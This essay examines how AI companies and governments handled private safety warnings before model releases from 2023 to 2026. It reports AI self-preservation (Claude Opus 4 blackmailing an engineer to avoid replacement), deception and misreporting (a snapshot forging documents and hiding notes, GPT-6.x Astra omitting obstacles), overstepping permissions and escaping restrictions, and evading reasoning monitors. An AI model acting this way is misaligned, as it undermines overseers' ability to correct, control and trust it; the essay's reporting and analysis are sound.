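Two chatbot launches in early 2023 followed clearer warnings. In February, Microsoft opened a preview of its new Bing, which ran on OpenAI's technology, to a limited group of users. Within days the chatbot had told a newspaper columnist that its name was Sydney and that it loved him. Mollman (2023) found in *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* that a user in India had complained about a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney on the company's support forum on 23 November 2022. The title quotes one of the replies the user said he had received. Mollman could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor to the new Bing and that it had begun testing the feature in India in late 2020.

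The complaint was detailed enough to investigate. It included the chatbot's words and the remark that had prompted them, a comparison with a robot called Sofia. But it was a single post on a public forum, and the support representative who answered did not appear to know what the user was describing. The complaint may never have reached anyone with a say in the launch.

OpenAI warned Microsoft to slow down the release of its AI technology in Bing, according to a June 2023 *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI's Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing*. OpenAI was concerned that the model needed more training and that reducing inaccurate or bizarre answers would take time. Microsoft could have acted on the warning by waiting.

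Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, defended the public trial by saying that nobody could have discovered such conversations in a laboratory. The company attributed the strange answers partly to very long chats, which it then capped. Scott had a point, since few testers talk to a chatbot for as long as a determined user does, but his argument is weaker because Microsoft had already tested an earlier version outside the laboratory, in India. The company said that it had used what it learned there to prepare the new Bing, which it released to a limited group first.

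In February 2023 a Google employee posted an internal message calling the company's Bard chatbot "worse than useless" and asking the company not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people saw the message, and many agreed. That phrase was too vague to show executives what to fix, but employees had also found that Bard gave advice on scuba diving and landing a plane that could cause serious injury or death, according to Windows Central's *Google reportedly ignored warnings before launching the 'worse than useless' Bard*. Google could have asked Bard the same questions again before launch and measured how often it gave dangerous answers.

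A formal risk evaluation also concluded that Bard was not ready. Digital Trends, citing a Bloomberg investigation, reported that Google's AI governance lead, Jen Gennai, overruled it in March. Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone. Google said it was still investing in the teams that apply its AI principles, and 9to5Google noted that Bard told users it might display inaccurate information. That notice helps careful readers who can check an answer later, but it does little to protect someone following emergency instructions.

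There is no record of Microsoft or Google citing a good test score against these warnings. Both were rushing to release a chatbot after ChatGPT's success, which is enough to explain why they went ahead. The two launches show that companies have disregarded specific private warnings, but not that benchmark results were the reason.

### Grok's image editing and a measure of attention

At xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, the measure competing with safety warnings was how long people used the product. Elon Musk, who runs the company, promoted this measure, called "user active seconds", in meeting after meeting during 2025, according to people who spoke to Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin for *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*. Meanwhile, safety teams at his social network X repeatedly warned management that its AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities,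 possibly illegally. The reporters do not date each warning, but by June 2025 users were publicly complaining that Grok would undress women in photographs. One post about it had more than 27 million views.

In December xAI built its image-editing tools into X, where anyone with an account could use them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, of which some 23,000 appeared to show children. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors, that Grok would refuse illegal requests and that the company would fix any bug that let someone get round this. His denial doesn't contradict the estimate, because the group counted sexualised images, not only nude ones. Neither xAI nor X answered the reporters' detailed questions.

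These warnings were specific enough to act on, since they identified the tool, the likely misuse and the legal problem. X's filters also had a known gap. They mostly found child abuse material by matching it against a database of existing illegal images, which would not catch a newly edited photograph. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that in mid-January xAI blocked the Grok account on X from editing images of real people into revealing clothing. The company could presumably have done the same in December. Siddiqui and colleagues found that, despite the block, US users could still make such images in the separate Grok app.

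Poor organisation may explain part of the failure. X's safety teams struggled to find out whom to contact at xAI, whose own AI safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. No published document shows an executive weighing the warnings against the usage figures and choosing usage. But the company had a precise number for attention, which its owner kept raising, and apparently no equivalent number for the harm.

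### The warning about monitoring at OpenAI

More recently, two OpenAI employees warned executives by email that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. They sent the warning months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time, and they added no new security measures, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The newspaper, which saw the messages, disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI replied that it takes safety concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them, but recognises that it needs to move faster on security.

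The employees warned of a specific gap, which OpenAI later filled by requiring close monitoring during training. Their warning also complicates the chief scientist's explanation that the company had underestimated the model, because at least two people had told executives that the monitoring was inadequate. The executives cited the release schedule as their reason for going ahead, and the emails, as reported, include no mention of a test result that reassured them.

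Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have since raised fears about unreleased models (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Executives at both companies can still act on those warnings before a launch.

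## When have private findings stopped or narrowed a release?

Companies have also changed their launch plans because of private findings. Three such decisions are unusually well documented: Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and OpenAI's on GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Each model was more capable than its predecessor, so the company had a commercial reason to release it widely.

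### Claude Opus 4

Before launching Opus 4, Anthropic hired Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, to examine an early snapshot of the model. The snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model Apollo had studied. It forged legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-spreading computer worms. When Apollo asked follow-up questions, it sometimes kept up the deception. Apollo didn't think the snapshot was capable enough for its deception to cause a catastrophe, but advised Anthropic not to deploy the snapshot, even internally.

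Anthropic published this advice and a reply in the model's system card. Its staff had seen much the same behaviour and attributed most of it to a training fault that left the snapshot far too willing to follow harmful instructions in its system prompt, the text that sets a model up for a task. Most of Apollo's tests used system prompts that told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", which would have exposed this fault. Anthropic made several rounds of corrections, including restoring a dataset it had accidentally left out of training. It thought Apollo's scenarios looked artificial but still found the increase in deception since its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, highly concerning.

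Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests for the final model. It relied instead on similar scenarios in its own automated audit, and judged that the model now behaved roughly like others already on the market. This was the weakest step in the decision, because Anthropic had hired Apollo to reduce the risk of blind spots in its own assessment, then used that same assessment to answer Apollo's warning.

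The final model also did badly in one of Anthropic's own tests. In a fictional office scenario, Opus 4 read that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. It tried to blackmail him in 84 per cent of runs even when the replacement shared its values, a higher rate than earlier models showed. The scenario left it no other way to avoid replacement. Anthropic decided that this was not a major new risk, because the model acted openly and rarely behaved like this outside extreme situations.

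Apollo's advice therefore stopped one version of Opus 4 at most. Anthropic already knew about the fault and might have corrected it without Apollo.

Other private findings led Anthropic to restrict the final model. Opus 4 did better than its predecessor on tasks related to acquiring dangerous viruses, and it worried the experts who red-teamed it. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for help with weapons, so the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decided to release it under the stricter AI Safety Level 3. The company added classifiers, programs that check questions and answers in real time and block dangerous ones about weapons. It also used more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the weights, but none of these measures addressed the deception that had worried Apollo.

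Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 and a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day. Fortune (2025) reported that both outperformed OpenAI's latest model on a software engineering benchmark. But only Opus 4 got stricter protections, because Sonnet 4's results on weapons tests had not risen enough to require them. The coding scores evidently did not determine how much protection each model needed.

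Anthropic had other reasons to be cautious. It had expected since Sonnet 3.7 that it might soon need these protections, and it wrote that adopting them early gave it time to test and refine them. Its policy also required them for any model it could not show was far enough below the threshold. The precaution may have been good publicity too. A shortage of computing power is an unlikely motive because the classifiers use more of it. Anthropic gave up very little because customers could still buy the model.

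### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave up more with Mythos Preview. Its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, found that the model could turn many of the previously unknown flaws it discovered into working attacks with little human help.

Public benchmarks only partly measured this ability. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 35 challenges from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. The model solved every one in all ten attempts, so the results could not show how far its ability extended beyond the test. CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real software, was more informative. Mythos Preview scored 0.83, compared with 0.67 for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

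Tests closer to a real attack showed a larger jump. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts to write attacks based on flaws in the Firefox browser. On a formal version of that task, Mythos Preview reliably picked out the most useful flaws and exploited them, although the test left out some of the browser's defences. Outside testers found that Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network, which no other leading model had done. They estimated that the attack would take an expert more than ten hours. The result applies to small networks with weak security.

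Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of what people might do with it, despite its good results. The company had reported a "striking leap" on many benchmarks and called it the best-aligned model it had trained by essentially every available measure. Anthropic monitored its partners but did not automatically block their suspicious requests, to let them use the model fully for defence.

thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, found it alarming that Anthropic's policy had missed this risk and so had not required the restriction, especially since the company already knew about the model when it issued version 3. Anthropic announced that version on the day it made an early Mythos Preview available to staff. It may not yet have known how good the model was at hacking, but it had already seen signs in training that its general abilities would be very strong. thezvi took some reassurance from the outcome,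 and argued that a company willing to do the sensible thing will do it without being told, while a written policy won't save anyone from a company that isn't.

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the counterpart of Mythos Preview for the general public. In April it had said it planned to safeguard such models by blocking uses that are almost never innocent, such as writing computer worms, and in most cases also riskier work that has some legitimate uses, such as writing attack code. The private findings thus delayed wide access to this level of ability by about two months and probably influenced the terms of that access.

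Publicity is the obvious alternative explanation, since calling a model too powerful to sell is very good advertising. thezvi replies that an invented danger would have backfired, because Anthropic had identified numerous real bugs and secured the cooperation of the biggest technology and security companies. This is good evidence that the ability existed, but weaker evidence about the motive, because a true finding can also be good publicity.

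A shortage of computing power is harder to rule out as the reason for limiting the release. A few partners would use less computing power than the general public, and a company short of chips might prefer to cite safety. Anthropic did not mention a shortage. If there was one, it had eased enough by June for the company to offer Fable 5 to everyone.

Anthropic decided to restrict the model three months before the escapes of summer 2026, so those incidents cannot explain the decision. Politics might have had some influence, because the US government was trying to stop using Anthropic's products at the time and the company had reason to look responsible. Anthropic was also already developing its next models for general release, so it knew it was probably delaying sales more than losing them. That would have made the decision easier, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic restricted this model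 and not earlier ones, which also had successors on the way.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was the model's own behaviour. The company's safety head, Saachi Jain, told the *Wall Street Journal*, in a report carried by Mint, that the model's inaccurate reporting and overreach were worse than GPT-6 Astra's. The overreach included using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

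The same report described the model as better at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but gave no benchmark scores. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 57.7 per cent on the coding benchmark Terminal Bench 4.0 and 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, and topped most leaderboards, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*.

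GPT-6.1 Astra's main improvement, giving up less on hard tasks, may have had the same cause as one of its faults, exceeding its permissions. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its permissions and stopping it from giving up. A benchmark that checks only whether the model finished the task could count an unauthorised shortcut as a success, so the score might rise as the model's behaviour got worse.

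OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, a day before its annual developer conference. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reported that the company planned to find the cause of the faults, reward correct behaviour in further training, and keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6.

The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. It scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, at less than a third of the cost, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's summary of the safety results, in which the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better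 at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

Leaving out obstacles seems very similar to the inaccurate reporting that helped lead OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI thought the problem important enough to give "Blocker Deception" its own section in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra may well have been much more honest than the cancelled model, but outsiders would need the cancelled model's results to tell whether OpenAI had fixed the fault or accepted a milder form of it.

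It is also unclear what safety standard OpenAI applied to GPT-6 Astra, which stayed on sale throughout. OpenAI had described it as better than its predecessor at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. But at launch, Transformer highlighted findings in the model's system card that it was much harder to monitor than earlier models and remarkably aware of being tested. On the day OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI may have been asking whether GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra, which is easier to answer than whether either was safe enough.

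Several things besides the test results could have pushed OpenAI towards cancelling:

- **Publicity.** Some people suspected a stunt to excite investors. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, thought this unlikely, because investors were reacting badly to safety worries and some users were promising to switch to Anthropic.
- **Computing power.** A large model is expensive to run, and the successor did some of the same work far more cheaply than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI did not give cost as a reason.
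- **Recent incidents.** OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and gained access to Australian government systems. On 20 September, another model in training got round its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, and stressed that the model was not GPT-6.1 Astra.
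- **Political pressure.** A Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue agents, and Florida's attorney general had been suing OpenAI since June, as Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* noted. But President Trump was dismissing calls for stronger guardrails, CBS News reported, so the pressure was not all in one direction.
- **A successor close behind.** OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two smaller models the week before, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*. With a new flagship already on sale and the next one seven weeks away, cancelling the version between them cost relatively little.

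The recent incidents are probably the most important of these. Agents that ignored their limits had just embarrassed OpenAI around the world, and GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor at staying within its limits. The same test results might not have stopped a launch a year earlier. But outside pressure cannot be the whole explanation, because by mid-November OpenAI was selling GPT-6.1 Sol, a smaller model from the same generation. Something specific to Astra must also have mattered, most likely its test results.

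### Should a company make this decision alone?

Jackson gave OpenAI credit for cancelling the model but argued that no private company should make this decision. The company with the best model on the market makes more money, so even if OpenAI keeps behaving sensibly, a competitor may not. He wanted governments to be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight and a way to find out how OpenAI reached it. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and found it peculiar that anyone was debating whether to sell it. He acknowledged that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely the model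 was to cause harm.

A reader of Jackson's article replied that only the company that made a model can decide not to release it. That is true, and nobody in this debate wants to force OpenAI to sell a model it considers unsafe. But the company's sole authority matters much more when it decides to release a model. If Jain's team had been overruled, the public might have learned about the test results on launch day or not at all. A rule that let companies withhold a model on their own, but required someone else's agreement to release one, would address most of Jackson's concern without changing OpenAI's September decision.

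Mythos Preview is a harder case because Anthropic also decided who got the model. Its chosen partners could search their own software for flaws months before other organisations had anything comparable. Anthropic may have chosen well, but a hospital or a small government left off the list had as much to lose from an attack and no say in the selection.

### The known cases side by side

The table covers cases in which a company had a private warning, or at least a private worry, when it made its release decision. Llama 4 is not included because no such warning about it is publicly known. Some entries concern severe risks and others ordinary faults, so the outcomes are not equally good or bad.

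| Case | Private warning | What favoured going ahead | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | No specific finding, only uncertainty about the effects of machine-written text | Not known | Held back at first |
| New Bing, February 2023 | A user's complaint about "Sydney"; OpenAI's advice to slow down | Rush to compete with ChatGPT | Limited preview went ahead |
| Bard, March 2023 | Dangerous advice; a risk evaluation that found it unready | Rush to compete with ChatGPT | Released |
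| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Expert testers felt it was "slightly" off | Good offline tests and A/B results | Released, then withdrawn within days |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Deception in an early snapshot; possible help with weapons | Strong coding scores | Released after retraining, with weapons safeguards |
| Grok image editing, December 2025 | Safety teams' warnings about sexual images | Drive to increase time spent on the product | Released, then partly restricted in January |
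| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Exceptional hacking ability | Large benchmark gains; good alignment results | Selected partners only |
| Apertus v1.5, 2026 | Unreliable warnings about harmful health advice in Serbian | Did better than other common open-weight models | Released |
| OpenAI's internal testing, 2026 | Two employees' warning about poor monitoring | Release schedule | Testing continued without new security measures |
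| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Hacking ability; hard to monitor; aware of tests | Top of most leaderboards | Released, with advanced hacking functions limited to selected testers |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | More deception and unauthorised action | Better at long tasks and writing | Withheld |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | More likely to omit obstacles from its reports | Record scores on several benchmarks | Released |

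These cases show that a private finding can stop or restrict the release of a model that does very well on ability tests. Companies may be more likely to act when the evidence is concrete. Anthropic had working attacks and OpenAI had poor results on alignment tests, whereas the GPT-4o testers had little more than a feeling. But solid evidence was not always enough. Bard had failed a formal evaluation, and the warnings about Grok described the exact misuse that followed. The two clearest refusals to release a model both date from 2026, when models were more dangerous and companies were under more scrutiny, so it is hard to tell how much the form of the evidence mattered.

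Counting the known outcomes would not show how often companies act on warnings, because outsiders hear about only some warnings, and not a random sample of them. Suppose that companies receive 100 serious warnings, act on 90 and ignore 10. If one in 30 of the warnings they acted on becomes public, and half of those they ignored, outsiders will know of three warnings that companies acted on and five that they ignored. Outsiders would wrongly conclude that companies ignore most warnings. The count could also overstate how often companies act on warnings, because a company has good reason to announce that it held back a dangerous model, but no reason to announce that it released a model despite an objection and nothing went wrong.

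Anthropic removed some passages from the public version of its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview because they could help people misuse models or were commercially sensitive. It made the full text available to its technical staff and promised to share it with some outside reviewers and ask them whether the redactions were appropriate.

The companies that publish the most are also the easiest to criticise. Apollo's advice against deploying Opus 4 became public because Anthropic included it in a system card on launch day. Fortune noted that Google and OpenAI were being criticised that spring for publishing model cards late or not at all, so a similar warning about one of their models could easily have stayed private.

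## What do governments rely on, and can they stop a release?

People who praised OpenAI for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra also wanted someone outside the company to have a say in such decisions. Governments' power over a release depends on where the company offers the model. The European Union and China can legally keep a model off their markets, while Britain can only advise. The United States has no law specifically for blocking dangerous models, but in June 2026 its government used export controls to force a model offline three days after launch.

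The main rules in early December 2026 were:

| | What brings a model under the rules | What officials see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | More than 10²⁵ training operations, or a decision by the European Commission | The developer's risk report; their own tests if they want them | Order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model; fine it |
| United States | A classified test of hacking ability, if the developer takes part | Unreleased models, some with weaker safeguards | No general power to block; export controls in one case |
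| California | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Published safety reports; private incident reports | Seek fines |
| United Kingdom | The developer's agreement | Unreleased models and their safeguards | Advise |
| China | A public service that could influence opinion | The company's test results; their own tests of the service | Refuse registration |

### Which models the rules cover

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or individual calculations. Ten thousand chips, each doing 400 trillion calculations a second, would reach that threshold in about 29 days. Training compute is a crude guide to danger, but a company can estimate it before the model exists. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that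 it will exceed the threshold.

Benchmarks matter mainly in disputed cases. A company can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the amount of computing used to train it, and the Commission can designate a model trained with less. Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria for such a designation, including the model's size, training data, number of users, and results on benchmarks and other evaluations of ability. A record score that a company advertises is therefore also evidence for regulating its model more strictly.

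California's disclosure law, SB 53, sets a threshold ten times higher, and its most extensive duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. China's rules depend on how a company will use the model. A company must register a generative AI service before offering it to the public in mainland China if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which covers most chatbots. It does not have to register a model that it uses only internally.

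The US federal government chose to measure models' hacking ability directly. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It told agencies to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models qualify. Developers can then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model.

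Publishing such a test would let developers train their models to score just below the threshold, and would show attackers which abilities the government most fears. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the secret standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. The federation proposes bringing in federally funded research centres as assessors, since they already do classified work and don't depend on developers for money.

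The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points to problems that better assessors would not solve. Developers may decline to take part in the review, officials may define the covered models too narrowly, and the review may be too short to find the risks.

The government finished the voluntary framework in early August, a White House official confirmed to CBS News (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House did not plan to publish it, three people told Axios (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026), and companies left out of the first meetings did not know what it contained. The text was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), so outsiders cannot see the test, the threshold or the procedure.

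### What officials see before a launch

Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following its Code of Practice. Under the code, they evaluate each covered model for four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Their methods can include benchmarks, red-teaming, uplift trials and simulations, and they are usually expected to involve outside evaluators. They report the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, normally by the time they launch the model. The AI Office starts with evidence that the developer selected and wrote up, but it can demand further documents or test the model itself.

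US officials can often examine the model directly. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024 and signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the new agreements a sharp change for an administration that had prioritised rapid innovation. Meta was not among the five companies. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, but it still had no permanent legal standing.

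The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reported that developers also give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards, and that CAISI staff can test models in classified settings. A public benchmark run on the finished product would miss much of what these versions can do.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also gets its access by agreement. Before Claude Fable 5 launched, UK AISI, the US government, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), none of them found a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of help the model is meant to refuse.

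In China, the company does much of the testing itself, following a detailed national standard. The company compiles a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 listed risks, from subversion to discrimination and breaches of privacy. Human reviewers check the answers to at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90 per cent must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions, and no more than 5 per cent of a set it should answer. Local officials try out the service before registering it.

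These pass rates are easy to check, but they treat all failures alike. A model could give 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 and still pass, whether those answers were insults or usable instructions for a crime. The exam also deals mostly with what a chatbot writes, so a good result is very weak evidence about whether the model can hack a company or will exceed its permissions.

### Government findings that stay private

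Governments can keep inconvenient findings private, just as companies can. In June 2026, Trump administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting summarised by Gizmodo. Gizmodo added that CAISI would probably keep testing models internally. Senator Budd wrote to Cairncross and another White House official about the reported ban (Senator Budd's office, 2026). A month earlier, the Commerce Department had taken down its web page about the three new testing agreements without immediately explaining why, according to a Reuters report in ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*.

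An earlier government study also went unpublished. In October 2024 the US standards institute NIST, which now includes CAISI, helped run a two-day red-teaming exercise at a security conference in Virginia. Participants found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave, including by leaking personal data, *Wired* reported in August 2025. They also found weaknesses in NIST's own guidance on AI risks. NIST withheld the results, and people familiar with the matter told *Wired* that officials had feared a clash with the incoming Trump administration. The exercise covered products already in use, so withholding the results did not affect a launch, but it deprived other developers of a list of faults to look for in their own models.

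Keeping a working attack method secret is easier to defend than keeping an overall conclusion secret. CAISI could publish whether it thought a model's safeguards were adequate without describing how to defeat them. Under the current ban, outsiders cannot tell whether a company released a model with CAISI's approval or despite its objections.

### Powers to stop a release

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But companies do not need approval before launch, so even if officials start investigating on launch day, they will probably act only after many people have used the model. A recall also cannot retrieve copies of open weights that people have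 already downloaded.

China requires companies to register a service before launch, so officials can block its release by declining to register it. The company then has to fix the service or give up on offering it to the public.

UK AISI cannot stop a release. OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra after the institute's September report on the model's unauthorised attacks in simulations. Developers may still listen to the institute because it is good at finding faults and a critical public report would be embarrassing.

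California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, by the time they launch a new frontier model, a summary of their assessment of its catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law makes some private findings public, but a company that reports a serious danger can still release the model. OpenAI has backed the law. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), by the company's global affairs chief, calls for mandatory federal requirements based on what models can do.

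Trump's June order expressly avoided creating a federal licence for AI models, but ten days after he signed it, his government took Fable 5 off the market.

### How the US government took Fable 5 offline

According to a source close to Anthropic quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the company had told the government several times that it would release Fable 5 on 9 June, and officials did not object. On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round the model's safeguards. At least five other companies also called. On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. The source said they then gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw it, but did not explain the threat. A formal order followed that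 evening.

The order barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that Anthropic offered only to selected partners. It applied even to foreign nationals who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not check every user's nationality, so it cut off everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Export controls are poorly suited to stopping a release, because a company that could verify nationality could have kept serving Americans.

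Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, for one of them, to write code showing how to exploit it. Anthropic later gave other models the same tasks. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration. If so, the demonstration was poor evidence that Fable 5 was unusually dangerous.

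Anthropic had also warned at launch that people would find narrow jailbreaks, so discovering one should not have changed anyone's estimate of the risk much. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and saw the Amazon report through Anthropic, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions ordinary defenders ask. On this account, officials gave too much weight to a single private finding and too little to thousands of hours of private testing, some of it by their own government.

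The officials' position was more reasonable than it sounds. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so a more serious bypass would have given the public hacking abilities that no other product offered. That Friday, officials could not be sure how far Amazon's method would go. A source familiar with the government's thinking also complained that Anthropic had dismissed the report as isolated when it could have fixed the problem or paused access. Officials may have been judging the company's response as much as the jailbreak.

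Politics could have influenced them too. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, and the two sides were still in court in May, according to Tom's Hardware.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought this of the old safeguards, its tests do not explain why the model had to go offline. CAISI no longer publishes its findings, so outsiders cannot check Anthropic's account of what it concluded.

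Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set conditions for lifting the controls in a letter that Reuters saw. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. These conditions concern the company's conduct and do not require its safeguards to reach a particular score. Lutnick added that his department could reimpose the controls. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" because the US order had also cut off users in Europe.

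### Has a government test ever changed a release?

An administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the government. The next company affected was OpenAI, which on 26 June offered its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, after showing officials what the models could do. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the strongest of them was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but did not complete a working attack by itself. OpenAI placed the model below its Critical threshold.

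OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary (Fortune, 2026) and objected to making it the long-term default. But officials had forced a competitor's model offline two weeks earlier, so OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion. This is the clearest known case of the US government narrowing a release before launch. Neither side has said whether the request was based on a government test, OpenAI's own scores or a general comparison with Mythos.

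Other government tests have led to repairs. In 2025 CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. An attacker could have combined them to take control of a user's session. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* reports that the company fixed them within one business day. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. These findings were specific, and OpenAI could act on them without giving up a product.

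No frontier model's launch is publicly known to have been stopped by a government's own test. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that the US system for vetting models has little influence over outcomes. That seems right about CAISI, since the White House removed the agency's first choice of director after four days. It is less true of the government as a whole, because officials were powerful enough to take Fable 5 offline, though they were responding to phone calls from companies.

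### What would Congress change?

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from six companies signed a one-page accord. The companies promised to set up internal controls, have an internal team check them, bring in an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties and names no agency to supervise it, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. Sanger (2026) observed in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* that a company needs more government approvals for a new data centre than for the models the centre will help create.

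The accord also did not settle the question raised by events in June. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* welcomed the accord's flexibility but complained that companies still could not tell when, how or on what grounds the government might intervene.

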